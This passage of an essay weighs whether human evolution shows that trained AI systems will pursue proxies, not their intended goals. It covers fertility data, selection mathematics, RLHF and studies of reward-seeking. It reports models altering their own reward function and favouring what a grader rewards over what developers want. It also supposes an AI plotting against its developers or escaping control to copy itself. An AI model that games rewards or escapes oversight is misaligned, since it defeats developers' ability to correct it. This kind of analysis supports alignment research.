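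The advantage comes from the agent's limits. Given unlimited time, an agent rewarded only for not being hungry would also learn to drink first. *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) extends the idea to agents that plan ahead but can't plan far enough. Such agents can also do better by their designer's standard when their internal reward differs from it.

While the rules of the grid stay the same, disliking thirst doesn't hurt the agent overall. But if the rules changed so that it could eat while thirsty, its trips to the water would take time away from eating. Further learning wouldn't stop these trips, because the agent would still dislike being thirsty. Robin Hanson notes in *On Evolved Values* that evolved values have to produce roughly the same behaviour as a wish for many descendants only in the environments where selection took place.

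These models explain why a mismatch can arise even when selection works well. They also imply that the reason for proxies weakens as agents understand more and receive faster feedback. In Samuelson and Swinkels's model, that reason disappears for an agent with perfect understanding. The models therefore give some support to the probability claim for limited learners, but they don't suggest that every capable agent must have proxies as its goals.

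### Did our ancestors simply lack the concept?

Many critics think selection could hardly have strengthened a desire for genetic fitness, because no ancestral brain could represent it. *Thou Art Godshatter* observes that the idea of natural selection is less than two centuries old, and inclusive fitness is a newer and subtler idea. Language models, by contrast, learn about kindness, honesty and human wishes from text before reinforcement learning begins, so the intended goal is already available for training to strengthen.

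*Thoughts About how RLHF and Related "Prosaic" Approaches Could be Used* bases a proposal on this objection. It argues that RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), which rewards a model according to people's ratings, mainly strengthens whatever inside the model produced the well-rated answer. If the model gave a kind reply by simulating a kind character, training strengthens the simulation and perhaps the model's own concept of kindness. If the model instead reasoned that a kind reply would serve some unrelated goal, training strengthens that reasoning. The author therefore wants developers to start this training while a model is too weak to reason in this way, and to make it more intelligent afterwards.

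A commenter replied that early humans did have a concept very close to fitness, since they could count their grandchildren and compare the number with their neighbours'. If having the concept were enough, selection could have made grandchildren everyone's main ambition. The commenter said that a couple of grandchildren sounded nicer than none, but that a hundred sounded worse, and that wanting to read books influenced their everyday life far more. This is only one person's report, but the small number of serial sperm donors also suggests that few people want as many descendants as possible.

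The essay responds by listing what selection would have needed to make people want something. Some people had to want it already and use it in their planning. They also had to act on their plans and leave more descendants as a result, and their genes had to be able to strengthen or weaken the desire. The first condition failed for fitness. It may have held for grandchildren, in which case one of the others failed. The essay acknowledges that this makes the missing-concept theory consistent with the evidence but not a better explanation than its rivals.

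The formal models suggest that planning for grandchildren may often have failed to produce more of them. A woman of 20 who chose her friends, food and camp for the sake of her future grandchildren might wait until 40 to learn whether any of it had worked. By then she could have made thousands of decisions and have no way to tell which had helped. Someone who just liked food, friends and babies would have got feedback every day. If that is right, the grandchildren reply shows that having a concept isn't enough, but it leaves open whether a concept combined with quick feedback would be enough.

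Developers can grade a model's answer within seconds, so the human case is a poor guide to goals that can be checked that quickly. It is a better guide to goals such as improving someone's life over twenty years, because training can't wait for the results and will have to reward some earlier sign of success. The commenter suggested other obstacles that may have kept selection from making people want genetic fitness, including the resources that thinking requires, limited intelligence, the need to build on existing machinery, and the indirect route from genes to thoughts. The commenter expected indirectness to matter less in AI, and thought limited intelligence might matter less in future systems, but still expected RLHF to produce a collection of unreliable proxies for the intended goal, though perhaps somewhat better ones than humans have.

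Other critics of the objection reply, correctly, that understanding a concept doesn't by itself make someone care about it. A biologist can understand inclusive fitness and still want ice cream, and a powerful AI could understand human values without sharing them. But the biologist learned about fitness as a student, with most desires already in place, and selection has had almost no time to connect the concept to any of them. A language model acquires its concepts before it is trained with rewards. The biologist is therefore a closer match for an AI whose goals formed before it understood what its developers wanted.

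A stronger reply is that the same text also teaches a model about many other possible goals. A commenter on the RLHF essay used "pseudo-kindness" for any goal that passes for kindness in present models but would have nothing to do with it if a superintelligent system pursued it, such as producing text that the user would rate as kind. The author largely accepted the danger, and recommended training for corrigibility, a willingness to let people correct or restrain the system, instead of kindness. The author argued that even an imperfectly corrigible system would hold back from drastic steps such as seizing resources, so its imperfections would do less harm. The commenter answered that corrigibility has misleading proxies too, and expected only a narrow range of systems to correct themselves in this way.

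The ratings can also favour the wrong goal. Suppose that in 980 of 1,000 graded conversations the kindest answer also gets the highest rating, while in the other 20 the raters prefer flattery. In those 20, a model that aims for kindness will score lower than one that aims for high ratings. Both goals use concepts that the model already has, and this training would slightly favour the goal of high ratings.

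## Does humanity's reproductive success refute the argument?

People may care little about genetic fitness, but there are more than eight billion of them. Several critics think this should reassure AI developers. If natural selection produced agents that pursue other things and still multiply on this scale, an AI whose goals differed somewhat from its training objective might also do most of what its developers wanted. These critics dispute the severity claim, and they can accept the possibility claim and even the probability claim.

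### Scoring the species

Jacob Cannell (2023) makes the boldest version of this reply in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*. Cannell scores human evolution by roughly the number of copies of the genes that define humans. If a typical great ape species scores 1, humans score more than 10,000. In an AI catastrophe, humans would be extinct and so would score zero by their own standard. The evolutionary equivalent would be a species that became too intelligent to keep reproducing and died out, which hasn't happened to humans. Soares pointed out that people eat and have sex without reasoning about fitness. Cannell calls this a naive engineer's mistake, because Soares criticizes a detail of the design and ignores the score.

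Humans have certainly reproduced successfully. About 4 million people were alive 11,000 years ago, according to *Circling the drain*, an article on the extinction crisis. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) puts the population in 2024 at 8.2 billion, about 2,000 times as many. That is also more than 10,000 times the population of any other living great ape species. *Circling the drain* cites an estimate that, by weight, vertebrates in 2015 were 76% domesticated animals, 23% humans and only 1% wildlife. The estimate leaves out birds, amphibians, seals and sea lions. People and their livestock may also have raised the total mass of large land mammals about fourfold, from 0.04 to 0.17 billion tonnes of carbon, though *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* warns that the earlier figure is very uncertain.

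One of Cannell's supporters in the comments proposed measuring success by total body mass, and added that only cattle beat humans on this measure, because people breed them for food. This example weakens the reply, because cattle are numerous as a result of what farmers want, and their numbers would collapse if people lost their taste for beef and milk. Their high score today is therefore weak evidence of how they would fare under different conditions, and developers need to know how an AI would behave when conditions change.

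Two other versions of the reply depend less on counting. The first is that natural selection, in its broadest sense, favours whatever tends to exist, including genes, ideas, tools and even rocks at the bottom of mountains. Humans have a fair chance of lasting a very long time and perhaps of spreading to other galaxies, even though the urges that got them this far evolved for life 200,000 years ago. By this standard, humans may prove astonishingly successful.

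According to the second version, the drives that look misaligned caused the population boom. People who cared much more about having babies might have spent less time thinking about their surroundings and maintaining their communities. They might never have had an industrial revolution, and there might be fewer humans today. This is possible, but nobody can rerun history to test it.

### Births are falling

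Population size is slow to reflect changes in reproduction because it depends on births over the past eighty years or so. The United Nations puts global fertility at 2.25 births per woman, down from 3.31 in 1990. The population is still growing, mainly because earlier growth produced many young people who are now having children. This youthful age structure accounts for 79% of the increase the United Nations expects by 2054.

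A population needs about 2.1 births per woman to replace itself in countries where few people die young, and somewhat more elsewhere. One of Cannell's supporters pointed out in the comments that the world was still above 2.1, but that may no longer be enough to replace the population. Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026) quotes a paper in which the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick conclude that humanity is probably below replacement as of 2026, for the first time. They estimate global fertility at about 2.2 or lower and expect the population to peak at 9 billion in 2056, according to 红星新闻's *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平* (2026), a Chinese news report. The United Nations expects a peak of 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

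The decline could then be quick, as Geruso and Spears (2023) warn. If women everywhere had 1.5 children on average and replacement required 2.1, each generation would be about 71% as large as the one before. After ten generations, or roughly 300 years, the population would fall from 8.2 billion to about 280 million.

Even that would be 70 times as many people as 11,000 years ago. Cannell would count a future with only a few million people as at least a partial success, so by that standard falling fertility doesn't refute the reply. It does undermine any suggestion that reproduction keeps rising with human abilities. For a long time, the people with the most money, education and control over family size tended to have the fewest children, but that gap is now changing. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick find that most of the recent fall in fertility has come from outside the rich countries, and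 from women with less money and schooling. They suspect the cause is modern life in general, which makes it harder to have a third child and easier to have none.

### Do small families pay off later?

A defender of the success reply could say that small families are good for fitness in the long run. Parents with few children can spend more on each. If the children become richer as a result and leave more descendants, a couple who stop at two might eventually have more descendants than a couple who have four. *The offspring quantity–quality trade-off and human fertility variation* reports that many evolutionary demographers have made similar arguments.

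The advantage would have to be very large. If the four children have two children each, the two from the smaller family would have to average more than four each to produce more grandchildren. Wealth would have to more than double their fertility, but in most modern countries it has been associated with lower fertility.

Kaplan and colleagues tested the idea in 1995 on about 7,000 men in Albuquerque, New Mexico. Children from larger families had less education and lower incomes, but the researchers found no sign that men who had fewer children ended up with more grandchildren. In 2002, Kaplan, Lancaster and colleagues concluded that people in modern economies appear to have fewer children, and to produce and consume more wealth, than would maximize their fitness.

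Counting only as far as grandchildren might miss benefits of wealth that build up over several generations. In *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012) followed the descendants of about 14,000 Swedes born between 1915 and 1929. The descendants of people who had few children were more successful socially and economically for up to four generations, but there were fewer of them in the long term. The researchers rejected the theory that small families are genetically advantageous (Royal Society, *Small family size increases the wealth of descendants but reduces evolutionary success*, 2012). Bolund (2017) adds that coming from a large family did not reduce the survival, mating success or fertility of the grandchildren and great-grandchildren.

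The evidence is against the theory that having small families increases fitness in the long run, so small families do seem to depart from what fitness requires. But the Swedish data cover four peaceful generations and can't rule out a benefit that appears only in a disaster, when rich families might survive and poor ones might not.

Researchers disagree about which human desire is responsible for the decline in fertility. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* compares several theories. In one, contraception lowers fertility by separating sex from reproduction. In another, which Kaplan and colleagues developed, parents invest in their children's skills, and modern labour markets reward skills so well that parents can usefully invest almost without limit. If this theory is right, people can fall short of maximum fitness because they care so much about their children's success. That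 desire also fails as a proxy for fitness, but it is a much closer proxy than the desire for sex.

### Will selection raise fertility again?

Several commenters on Cannell's essay expected the fall in births to correct itself. People who love children, or who forget to use contraception, have more children than people who don't want any, so any genes that contribute to these traits should spread. They also expected high-fertility groups, such as the Amish, to replace the rest. Cannell similarly argues that if everyone else stopped reproducing, the genes of the few people who consciously pursue fitness would become more common.

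Differences in fertility can change a population quickly if children stay in the group they were born into. Suppose that 0.1% of people belong to a group that doubles each generation, while everyone else declines by a quarter. After seven generations, or about 200 years, the group makes up roughly half of the population. But if 40% of its children leave each generation and adopt everyone else's habits, the group makes up only about 2.5%. One commenter doubted that any group could keep its children in without being so rigid that the rest of society would regard it as abusive.

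Fertility shows no sign of recovering so far. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick fitted a statistical model to data from 236 countries and territories since 1950 and found that the country-specific trend was downward in 219 of them and had not levelled off in any. This shows that culture and economic conditions are currently changing fertility much faster than selection is raising it. It doesn't show that selection has stopped, since average fertility can fall everywhere while some families still have more children than others.

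Critics of Cannell object that evolution's "training loop" still running is little comfort if humans now change much faster than the loop can correct them. People could stop using DNA altogether within two hundred years, which may be a short time for evolution. Developers can correct an AI much faster than selection can correct humans, but they would still have to do it before the AI could stop them.

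### A gene can spread while its species shrinks

The main objection to Cannell is that selection favours variants that increase their share of the population, rather than large populations. A species can multiply without any of its variants gaining on the others. The pseudonymous writer TekhneMakre made this objection in the comments on Cannell's essay, using an example of two imaginary genes that affect both their carriers and the rest of the species.

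Carriers of gene A reproduce slightly more than other members of the species, but every copy of A makes everyone reproduce slightly less. It might, for instance, make animals grab food so roughly that they spoil some of it for everyone. To put numbers on this, suppose that carriers have 5% more offspring than others, and that A reduces everyone's reproduction by 20% once the whole population has it, and by proportionally less before then. Suppose also that each individual would leave exactly one surviving offspring if A did not exist, and that offspring inherit their parent's variant. If p is the share of the population that carries A, the average numbers of offspring are:

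carriers: 1.05 × (1 − 0.2p)

others: 1 × (1 − 0.2p)

The harm is the same for both groups, so it doesn't affect which group's share of the population grows. Carriers have 1.05 times as many offspring as non-carriers, so the ratio of carriers to non-carriers grows by 5% each generation. For A to go from 1% of the population to 99%, this ratio has to rise from 1/99 to 99, a factor of 9,801. That takes about 188 generations, since 1.05^188 ≈ 9,801. When everyone carries A, the average number of offspring is 1.05 × 0.8 = 0.84, so the population shrinks by 16% per generation.

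The population shrinks from the start, because A always harms the population more than it benefits its carriers. A species of 8 billion would fall to about a thousand by the time A reached 99%, unless lower numbers left more food for the survivors.

Gene B, by contrast, gives its carriers 5% fewer offspring but would raise everyone's reproduction by 20% if it spread through the whole species. Average reproduction would then be 0.95 × 1.2 = 1.14, and the population would grow by 14% per generation. But if B starts at 1%, it becomes rarer instead of spreading, falling to 0.1% in about 45 generations.

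If curiosity and inventiveness reduced the number of offspring people had while their inventions helped everyone equally, these traits were like gene B. The population boom may then be a result of the traits, but selection can't have favoured them for causing it. Inventive people may instead have had more surviving children than their neighbours. That would explain why the traits spread, but the reason would again be inventive people's larger share of the next generation, not the growth of the population.

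Another commenter objected that a relative measure gives absurd results. A gene that reduced a population from a million to ten while spreading to all ten survivors would get a perfect score, and if the species died out, the measure would give no result. But TekhneMakre was using the measure to describe which genes spread, and genes like A do spread. The objection would be a good one against someone who recommended the measure as a definition of success. A different commenter offered to change sides if anyone could show that B would become common under the same conditions, and nobody showed this.

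Cannell's better answer is that selection also acts on groups. If A spread through one local population and ruined it, neighbours without A could take over the land. Species that reproduce well also tend to leave more descendant species, and this was true long before humans. TekhneMakre doesn't deny this, but thinks nearly all the selection that shaped humans took place within populations. Selection within populations is also faster, which supports this view. If a species lasts a million years and a generation lasts 25, selection acts on its members for 40,000 generations before the species is replaced once. TekhneMakre concedes that while a species is spreading into new territory, selection comes closer to favouring large numbers, but only until the territory is full.

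Group benefits can matter more when they go to relatives. By Hamilton's rule, a trait that reduces its bearer's offspring by 0.05 and increases others' offspring by 0.2 in total can spread if the others' relatedness to the bearer is above 1/4. Gene B fails to spread because it helps the whole species, including its competitors. So cooperation can evolve without selection favouring a larger species.

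The rejoinder undermines Cannell's measure of success, but it doesn't show that humanity has failed. The shares of all the variants in a population always add up to 100%, whether the species is thriving or dying out. If the selection criterion is relative, it makes no sense to ask how well the species has done on it. We can only ask whether individuals do what would increase the share of their own genes, and most people with access to a sperm bank clearly don't.

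### Survival is useful for almost any goal

People would keep human genes in existence even if nobody cared about them. Someone who wants to paint, win a chess title or get rich has to stay alive to do it, and a living human body contains human genes. People have also wanted more food and less disease for all kinds of reasons, and the population grew as a result. In *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* (2023), a written debate with Cannell, TekhneMakre argues that such successes shouldn't count as alignment, because technology and power are useful whatever your final goal is. To find out what people want, we should look at what they do when they no longer need those things as a means to something else.

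This also answers the version of the reply in which selection favours existence. An AI with almost any goal would have a reason to keep itself running, so we might well expect advanced AI systems to be good at existing. This wouldn't reassure developers. Human survival protects human genes because people can't yet live without them. An AI's survival would protect people in the same way only while it needed them, for instance to supply its electricity and repair its hardware. An AI with other goals wouldn't produce what developers want for people, such as freedom or happiness, simply by staying in existence.

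Cannell replies that calling human success temporary begs the question. If critics assume that AI will wipe people out, or that people will abandon their genes, they can't use that future as evidence that alignment fails. So far, the population has grown enormously. Cannell is right that critics can't cite a catastrophe they only predict, but they can cite people's present intentions. One commenter imagined developers examining an AI's internal workings and finding that it was plotting to kill them. The developers would have strong evidence of danger even though they were all still alive. Cannell agreed that observing an AI's mental states would count as evidence.

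It is less clear what people intend for their genes. TekhneMakre hopes the era of copying DNA will end and is revolted by the idea of a humanity made up only of TekhneMakre's own copies. Another commenter said that nearly everyone whose opinion they knew would like to leave biology behind, but admitted that people interested in AI might not be typical. Cannell thinks such opinions are about as useful for predicting the future as opinions from 1900 would have been for predicting 2023. If people did move their minds into computers, it would be as hard to say whether their genes had succeeded as it is with Soares's silicon children.

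### No ruins of earlier civilizations

Cannell also argues that if intelligent species usually stopped reproducing, there might be ruins of cities built by dinosaurs or the ancestors of elephants, and traces of a lost civilization of whales. Nobody has found any, so Cannell infers that this kind of failure is not common.

How strongly the absence of ruins suggests that misalignment is rare depends on how many intelligent species we should have expected before humans. If the expected number was three, and every such species died out and left ruins, the chance of finding no ruins would be about 5%. (This is e⁻³, the probability of zero events when events are independent and the average is three.) If the expected number was 0.1, the chance would be about 90%, and the absence of ruins would be almost no evidence either way. One commenter on Cannell's essay favoured a combination of two explanations,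 that misalignment is common among intelligent species but such species are rare, and that intelligence usually leads a species beyond biology. On that view, the missing ruins are poor evidence that misalignment is rare.

Humanity's survival is a biased sample too. Anyone who asks how intelligent species usually fare belongs to one that hasn't died out yet, and this would be so whether 90% of such species survived or only 1%. Cannell acknowledges the bias but replies that humans could still have found themselves living among the remains of earlier species that failed. That is true, but the argument then depends again on how many earlier species there were, which nobody knows.

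### What would count as success for an AI developer?

The two sides also disagree about how much success is enough. TekhneMakre compares what people do with what they could do if they wanted fitness, and most people fall far short of that. Cannell compares humanity's actual reproductive success with extinction. One commenter guessed that a good human future would achieve about 1% of the maximum possible fitness. Cannell did not consider that a failure, because nobody would say that a person with $100 billion had failed to get rich just because $100 trillion might be possible.

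When the question is whether AI will kill everyone, it is fair to ask only for a result well above zero, and Yudkowsky and Soares set a similarly low standard for a safe AI. But such a standard has to measure something people care about, and the number of copies doesn't. A chatbot that escaped its developers' control and copied itself onto a million stolen computers would be hugely successful by the standard that makes humans a success, though its developers would call it a disaster. Developers need to know what a system will do with abilities and opportunities it didn't have in training. The closest human equivalent is what individuals do when they have new ways to spread their genes.

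Cannell thinks alignment should be judged across a population rather than in individuals. In many species, most individuals never reproduce, and selection works because some fail where others succeed. A population can therefore be well aligned even when almost none of its members are. If the future contains many AI systems with different goals, their differences might cancel out and leave whatever concern for people they share.

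Averaging can do this under the right conditions. Suppose each of 10,000 AI systems gives human welfare a weight of 1 and some private goal a weight of 10, and the private goals are unrelated to one another. When their preferences are averaged, the private goals have a combined strength of about 10 / √10,000 = 0.1, while human welfare still has a weight of 1. But this result depends on the private goals being unrelated and on the systems settling their differences by averaging. Ten thousand copies of one model would have the same private goal, and it would still outweigh human welfare by ten to one. Models from different companies might also have similar private goals if the companies used similar data and methods.

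Cannell's optimism also depends on no single system taking over. In *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, Cannell imagines a medieval person who gains control of the world by magic and remakes it to suit their own desires. Cannell gives a 50% to 90% chance that the resulting world would still score reasonably well on genetic fitness, and agrees that the remaining 10% to 50% would be a high risk of doom if an AI had that control instead.

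## Did natural selection have an objective that humans could fail?

Cannell and TekhneMakre judge humanity differently, but both assume that natural selection provides a standard to judge it by. Sotala disputes that assumption in a 2023 post, arguing that inclusive genetic fitness only measures how strongly selection favours a trait, and that selection had no aim that people could have failed to adopt. If Sotala is right, the first line of the argument from evolution needs rewording, and it is less clear what humans are supposed to be misaligned with.

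### Fitness as a tally

Sotala imagines a breeder who prefers pale moths. One gene affecting colour has a pale and a dark variant. A population of 100 moths carries 200 copies of the gene, of which 120 are pale. The breeder lets all the moths with two pale copies breed, 75% of those with one of each, and 50% of those with two dark copies. If each chosen moth passes on 100 copies of the gene, the pale variant goes from 120 copies to 5,400 and the dark one from 80 to 2,600. Fitness here is the number of new copies per original copy, which is 45 for the pale variant and 32.5 for the dark one.

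Suppose a breeder wants pale moths. Pale moths then have higher fitness because of that preference, and dark moths would have it if the breeder preferred them instead. Sotala finds it strange to say that the breeder is optimizing for fitness, and points out that the arithmetic is the same if birds do the selecting.

In nature, the favoured trait can also reverse. Most peppered moths in England used to be pale, because birds had trouble seeing pale ones. When factories blackened the cities, dark moths became harder to see and spread, and when the pollution cleared, pale ones took over again. In some bacteria, the favoured strain changes in a cycle. A strain that makes both a toxin and an antidote kills off its competitors. Once all the survivors are immune, making the toxin wastes energy, so strains that make only the antidote do better. With no toxin around, making the antidote wastes energy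 too, and strains that make neither take over. These have no defence against the toxin, so a strain that makes both can invade again. Sotala concludes that there is no single thing that evolution selects for.

A defender can reply that the rule never changed. An investment firm that dismisses its worst-performing managers every year may keep the ones who buy oil shares one year and the ones who avoid them the next. We can accurately describe the firm as selecting for buying oil shares and then against it, or as selecting for profit throughout. The first description, which is Sotala's kind, is more useful for predicting what the surviving managers are like, while the second, the defender's, explains why the favoured trait changed. So the moths and bacteria refute the first line of the argument if it means that selection pushed steadily towards one kind of creature, but not if it means only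 that one rule decided which variants spread.

### What Fisher's theorem guarantees

The fundamental theorem of natural selection, which the statistician and biologist R. A. Fisher published in 1930, covers only the part of the change in average fitness that selection causes by changing gene frequencies. This part equals the variance in fitness due to the separate, additive effects of genes. A variance can't be negative, so this part of the change never lowers average fitness. But the theorem places no limit on changes in average fitness from other causes, such as a colder climate, a new disease or the population's own new make-up. It is therefore narrower than the idea readers often find in it, that selection pushes steadily towards a fitter population.

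In Sotala's example, some descendants of a fruit-bearing bush evolve trunks. The new trees spread because they shade their neighbours and take their water and nutrients, but a trunk uses energy that could have gone into fruit. Suppose that half the plants are bushes that leave 1.0 surviving seedling each and half are trees that leave 1.2, so the average is 1.1. In the next generation, trees make up 54.5% of the plants, and if nothing else changed, the average would rise to 1.109. That gain of 0.009 is the variance in fitness, 0.01, divided by the average, as the theorem requires when generations don't overlap. But more trees cast more shade. If the extra shade reduces every plant's surviving seedlings by 2%, the average falls to 1.087, below the original 1.1.

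Selection therefore doesn't reliably raise average fitness, as TekhneMakre's example of a harmful gene also showed. Anyone who wants to find an objective in natural selection has to look at individual organisms instead.

### Organisms that look like maximizers

Hamilton's model implied that organisms should evolve to act as if they were maximizing inclusive fitness. In his "formal Darwinism" project, the biologist Alan Grafen tries to prove a general link of this kind between changes in gene frequencies and the design of organisms. In the 2018 book *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, the philosopher Samir Okasha distinguishes treating the organism as an agent from treating natural selection itself as an agent that chooses between variants. Statements that evolution "wanted" people to have children sound as if they treat selection as the agent, but biologists have fought over treating the organism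 as one.

The dispute over inclusive fitness theory became public in 2010, when Martin Nowak, Corina Tarnita and E. O. Wilson questioned the theory's value in *Nature*. Woodford (2019), in *Evaluating inclusive fitness*, reports that 137 biologists signed one of the critical replies. Nowak and Allen (2015), in *Inclusive Fitness Theorizing Invokes Phenomena That Are Not Relevant*, stood by the criticism and accused the theory's defenders of "dubious mathematics".

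Much of the technical trouble with inclusive fitness arises because it adds up the separate effects of each individual's actions, and those effects can't always be separated. Suppose two hunters can catch a deer together but neither can alone. Crediting each with the whole deer counts it twice, and there is no natural way to split the credit.

When variants differ only slightly, the problem nearly disappears. If each hunter turns up half the time, they catch the deer on 25% of days. If one hunter turns up 51% of the time, the chance of a catch rises by 0.5 percentage points. If both do, it rises by 1.01 points, almost exactly the sum of their separate effects. This is roughly why Birch (2017), in *The inclusive fitness controversy*, holds that the assumptions behind inclusive fitness are unlikely to be exactly true in real populations but are approximately true under a certain kind of weak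 selection. Hamilton thought that this kind of selection built complex adaptations.

Levin and Grafen (2019) adopt Birch's position in *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design*. They accept that counting offspring predicts gene frequencies correctly in a wider range of models, but argue that biologists could hardly study social behaviour without the idea of inclusive fitness. *Extending the range of additivity in using inclusive fitness* goes further and recovers the maximization result by assuming that organisms mix their behaviours with certain probabilities.

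Wild and West (2026), in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, defend Hamilton's measure against a proposal to replace it in textbooks with "folk inclusive fitness", which counts all of an individual's offspring plus all of its relatives' offspring, the latter weighted by relatedness. They argue that the folk version doesn't by itself predict which way selection will go.

Critics of the argument from evolution can fairly say that biologists don't agree on exactly what quantity organisms are designed to maximize. But this disagreement does little to show that humans are aligned. Few men imitate prolific sperm donors, who do better than most men by offspring number, inclusive fitness and the folk version of it. Defenders of inclusive fitness also don't say that any animal wants it.

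### The same multiplier in two equations

The usual equation for selection between two variants of a gene, A and a, shows what fitness does:

change in p = p(1 − p)(w_A − w_a) / w̄

Here p is A's share of all the copies, w_A and w_a are the two fitnesses, and w̄ is the average fitness. For the breeder's moths, the average is 0.6 × 45 + 0.4 × 32.5 = 40, so the pale variant's share rises by 0.6 × 0.4 × 12.5 / 40 = 0.075, from 60% to 67.5%. The difference in fitness sets the direction and speed of the change. If p is zero, the variant doesn't exist and selection can't favour it, however useful it would be.

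REINFORCE, one of the simplest reinforcement learning algorithms, has an update rule with a similar form:

change in θ = α × G × ∇ log π(a | s)

θ is again the list of parameters, α is the step size, or learning rate, and π(a | s) is the probability that the system takes action a in situation s. G is the return, the total reward that followed the action. The last factor is the direction in which the parameters must move to make that action more likely, and the return determines how far they move. A negative return moves them the other way.

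We can make the resemblance exact enough to check. Take a system with one parameter θ that chooses action A with probability x = 1/(1 + e^−θ) and action B otherwise. The gradient of the log-probability is 1 − x when it chooses A and −x when it chooses B. It chooses A a fraction x of the time, so on average θ changes by αx(1 − x)(G_A − G_B). A small change in θ moves x by x(1 − x) times as much, which gives

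change in x ≈ α x²(1 − x)²(G_A − G_B)

This is the gene equation with a squared factor and without the division by the average. *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (2026) derives the same squared factor, plus noise terms, for agents that choose whether to cooperate. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) finds that, with more than two options, ordinary gradient ascent closely resembles the replicator equation, a standard equation for selection in continuous time. Natural gradient ascent, which measures a step by how much it changes the probabilities instead of the parameters, matches the equation exactly.

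The squared factor matters most for rare behaviour. With the same difference in fitness, a gene variant spreads about 25 times more slowly at 1% than at 50%. The one-parameter system learns about 640 times more slowly at 1% than at 50%. A system's existing tendencies therefore have an even stronger influence on what this kind of training can teach it.

### Is reward a target?

In 2022 the AI researcher Alex Turner argued that reward is not the optimization target of systems trained by reinforcement learning. A commenter under Sotala's post wrote that reward measures the strength of an update, as fitness measures the strength of selection. In the REINFORCE algorithm, reward multiplies the learning rate.

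Turner's example is a robot whose trainer presses a button to give it reward whenever it puts trash in a bin. While it works, its network is mostly processing information about trash and bins, so the reward updates strengthen those computations. If it later learns what the button does, nothing in its past training gives it a reason to seize the button. Proofs that a learner will end up maximizing reward usually assume that it tries every action. Most people avoid drug addiction because they never try the drug, whereas the same reasoning would imply that everyone becomes an addict.

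Turner also uses human evolution to argue that selecting for reward needn't produce agents that want reward. If selecting agents for a property always produced agents that wanted it, people would want genetic fitness, and they don't. Yudkowsky uses the same example as a warning. Both rely on the possibility claim.

We can't tell what a trained system wants from the update rule alone, though. We could fully describe how a university selects students by exam marks without mentioning their motives, yet some of those students will love the subject and others will care only about marks. Gwern objected to Sotala and Turner on similar grounds, saying that they make a minor point about algorithms with no planning built in. People can work out what would spread their genes without waiting for generations of selection, and a system that can plan might likewise work out what would earn reward.

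Turner has since withdrawn the argument's assumption that a system would learn about reward too late for the idea to influence its early decisions. A language model is trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so the later training can strengthen existing reward-seeking thoughts. Turner has come to consider reward-seeking more likely since 2022, but still doesn't expect it to arise spontaneously. In one experiment Turner cites, Anthropic's model Claude altered its own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

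Newer results are mixed. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run without safety training. They taught each version that its grader rewarded one behavior while its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often chose the behavior they had been taught the grader rewarded. But vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers released versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. So reward can become something like a goal in at least some training runs, but this doesn't follow from the equations.

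Training could also favour goals other than reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seeking as one of a family of simple motivations that training would favour as strongly as possible. Another might be a drive towards whatever preserves that drive's own influence over the system's behaviour. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a mathematical framework for these pressures. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward.

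### Do agents keep what training strengthened?

Critics draw a hopeful conclusion from this. If fitness and reward only scale the updates, we should predict an agent's behaviour from the traits that the process strengthened. Selection made people care about their offspring and feel sexual jealousy, and they still do. Sotala adds that the traits evolution favoured kept changing, whereas developers can train an AI for the same thing throughout, so the AI's alignment might last even better than ours.

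The commenter who drew the parallel with reward made a similar case about a maze-trained agent that kept going to the corner where the cheese used to be. The agent's behaviour looks inconsistent only if we assume that its goal was the cheese, since it was doing what it had done throughout training. Another reader was puzzled about how this view could ever be wrong. Selection favoured having two eyes, and people have two eyes, but that is hardly a prediction. The worry is justified, because "it went to the corner" and "it went to the cheese" describe the agent's training equally well. "It will keep doing what it did" is a prediction only when we know which description the agent will follow.

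Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show how much can depend on this. They derive a version of the Price equation, which biologists use to track the average level of a trait in a population:

change in average trait = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω Δs]

In their version, the population consists of the model's possible answers. The score s measures how much of the trait an answer has, and ω is the factor by which an update multiplies the answer's probability. The covariance is positive if answers with the trait gain probability on average. The last term covers changes in an answer's own score, and it is zero for traits that anyone can read off the text. If 40% of a model's answers follow a user's hint, and an update makes those answers 1.1 times as likely, the share rises to 44%, whatever the reward was meant to encourage.

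They tested the equation on a small language model that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each prompt could include a hint about the answer, but the reward depended only on whether the model answered correctly. When the hints in training were right at least half the time, the model followed almost every wrong hint in later tests. When they were right 10% or 25% of the time (25% is chance with four options), or when there were none, wrong hints had almost no effect. The equation matched the measured change in hint-following to within 3.3 percentage points.

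In another experiment, the researchers tracked internal features of a model as it learned to solve word problems, and the predicted and measured changes had a correlation of 0.98. These figures show that the calculation accurately accounts for changes, but not that it can forecast them, because it uses the model after each update as well as before it. *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* (2026) likewise describes the Price equation as a form of accounting that contains no independent law of evolution.

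The models were small and the tasks narrow, but the hint experiment distinguishes the trait that training strengthens from the result that it rewards, which the critics conflate in their conclusion. The model was rewarded for correct answers, but training strengthened its trust in hints, and it kept that trait.

Human reluctance to kill is a more encouraging example. One participant in the debate noted that ancestors who killed at random often died or became outcasts as a result, though violence sometimes helped them. High estimates put the average at about one killing for every four ancestors. Most people today find it very hard to kill and will give up a lot to avoid it. But a minority don't mind much, and the reluctance weakens when the method is unlike anything our ancestors used, such as a drone strike rather than a rock. The participant gave this record a B minus as a model for training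 AI systems not to kill.

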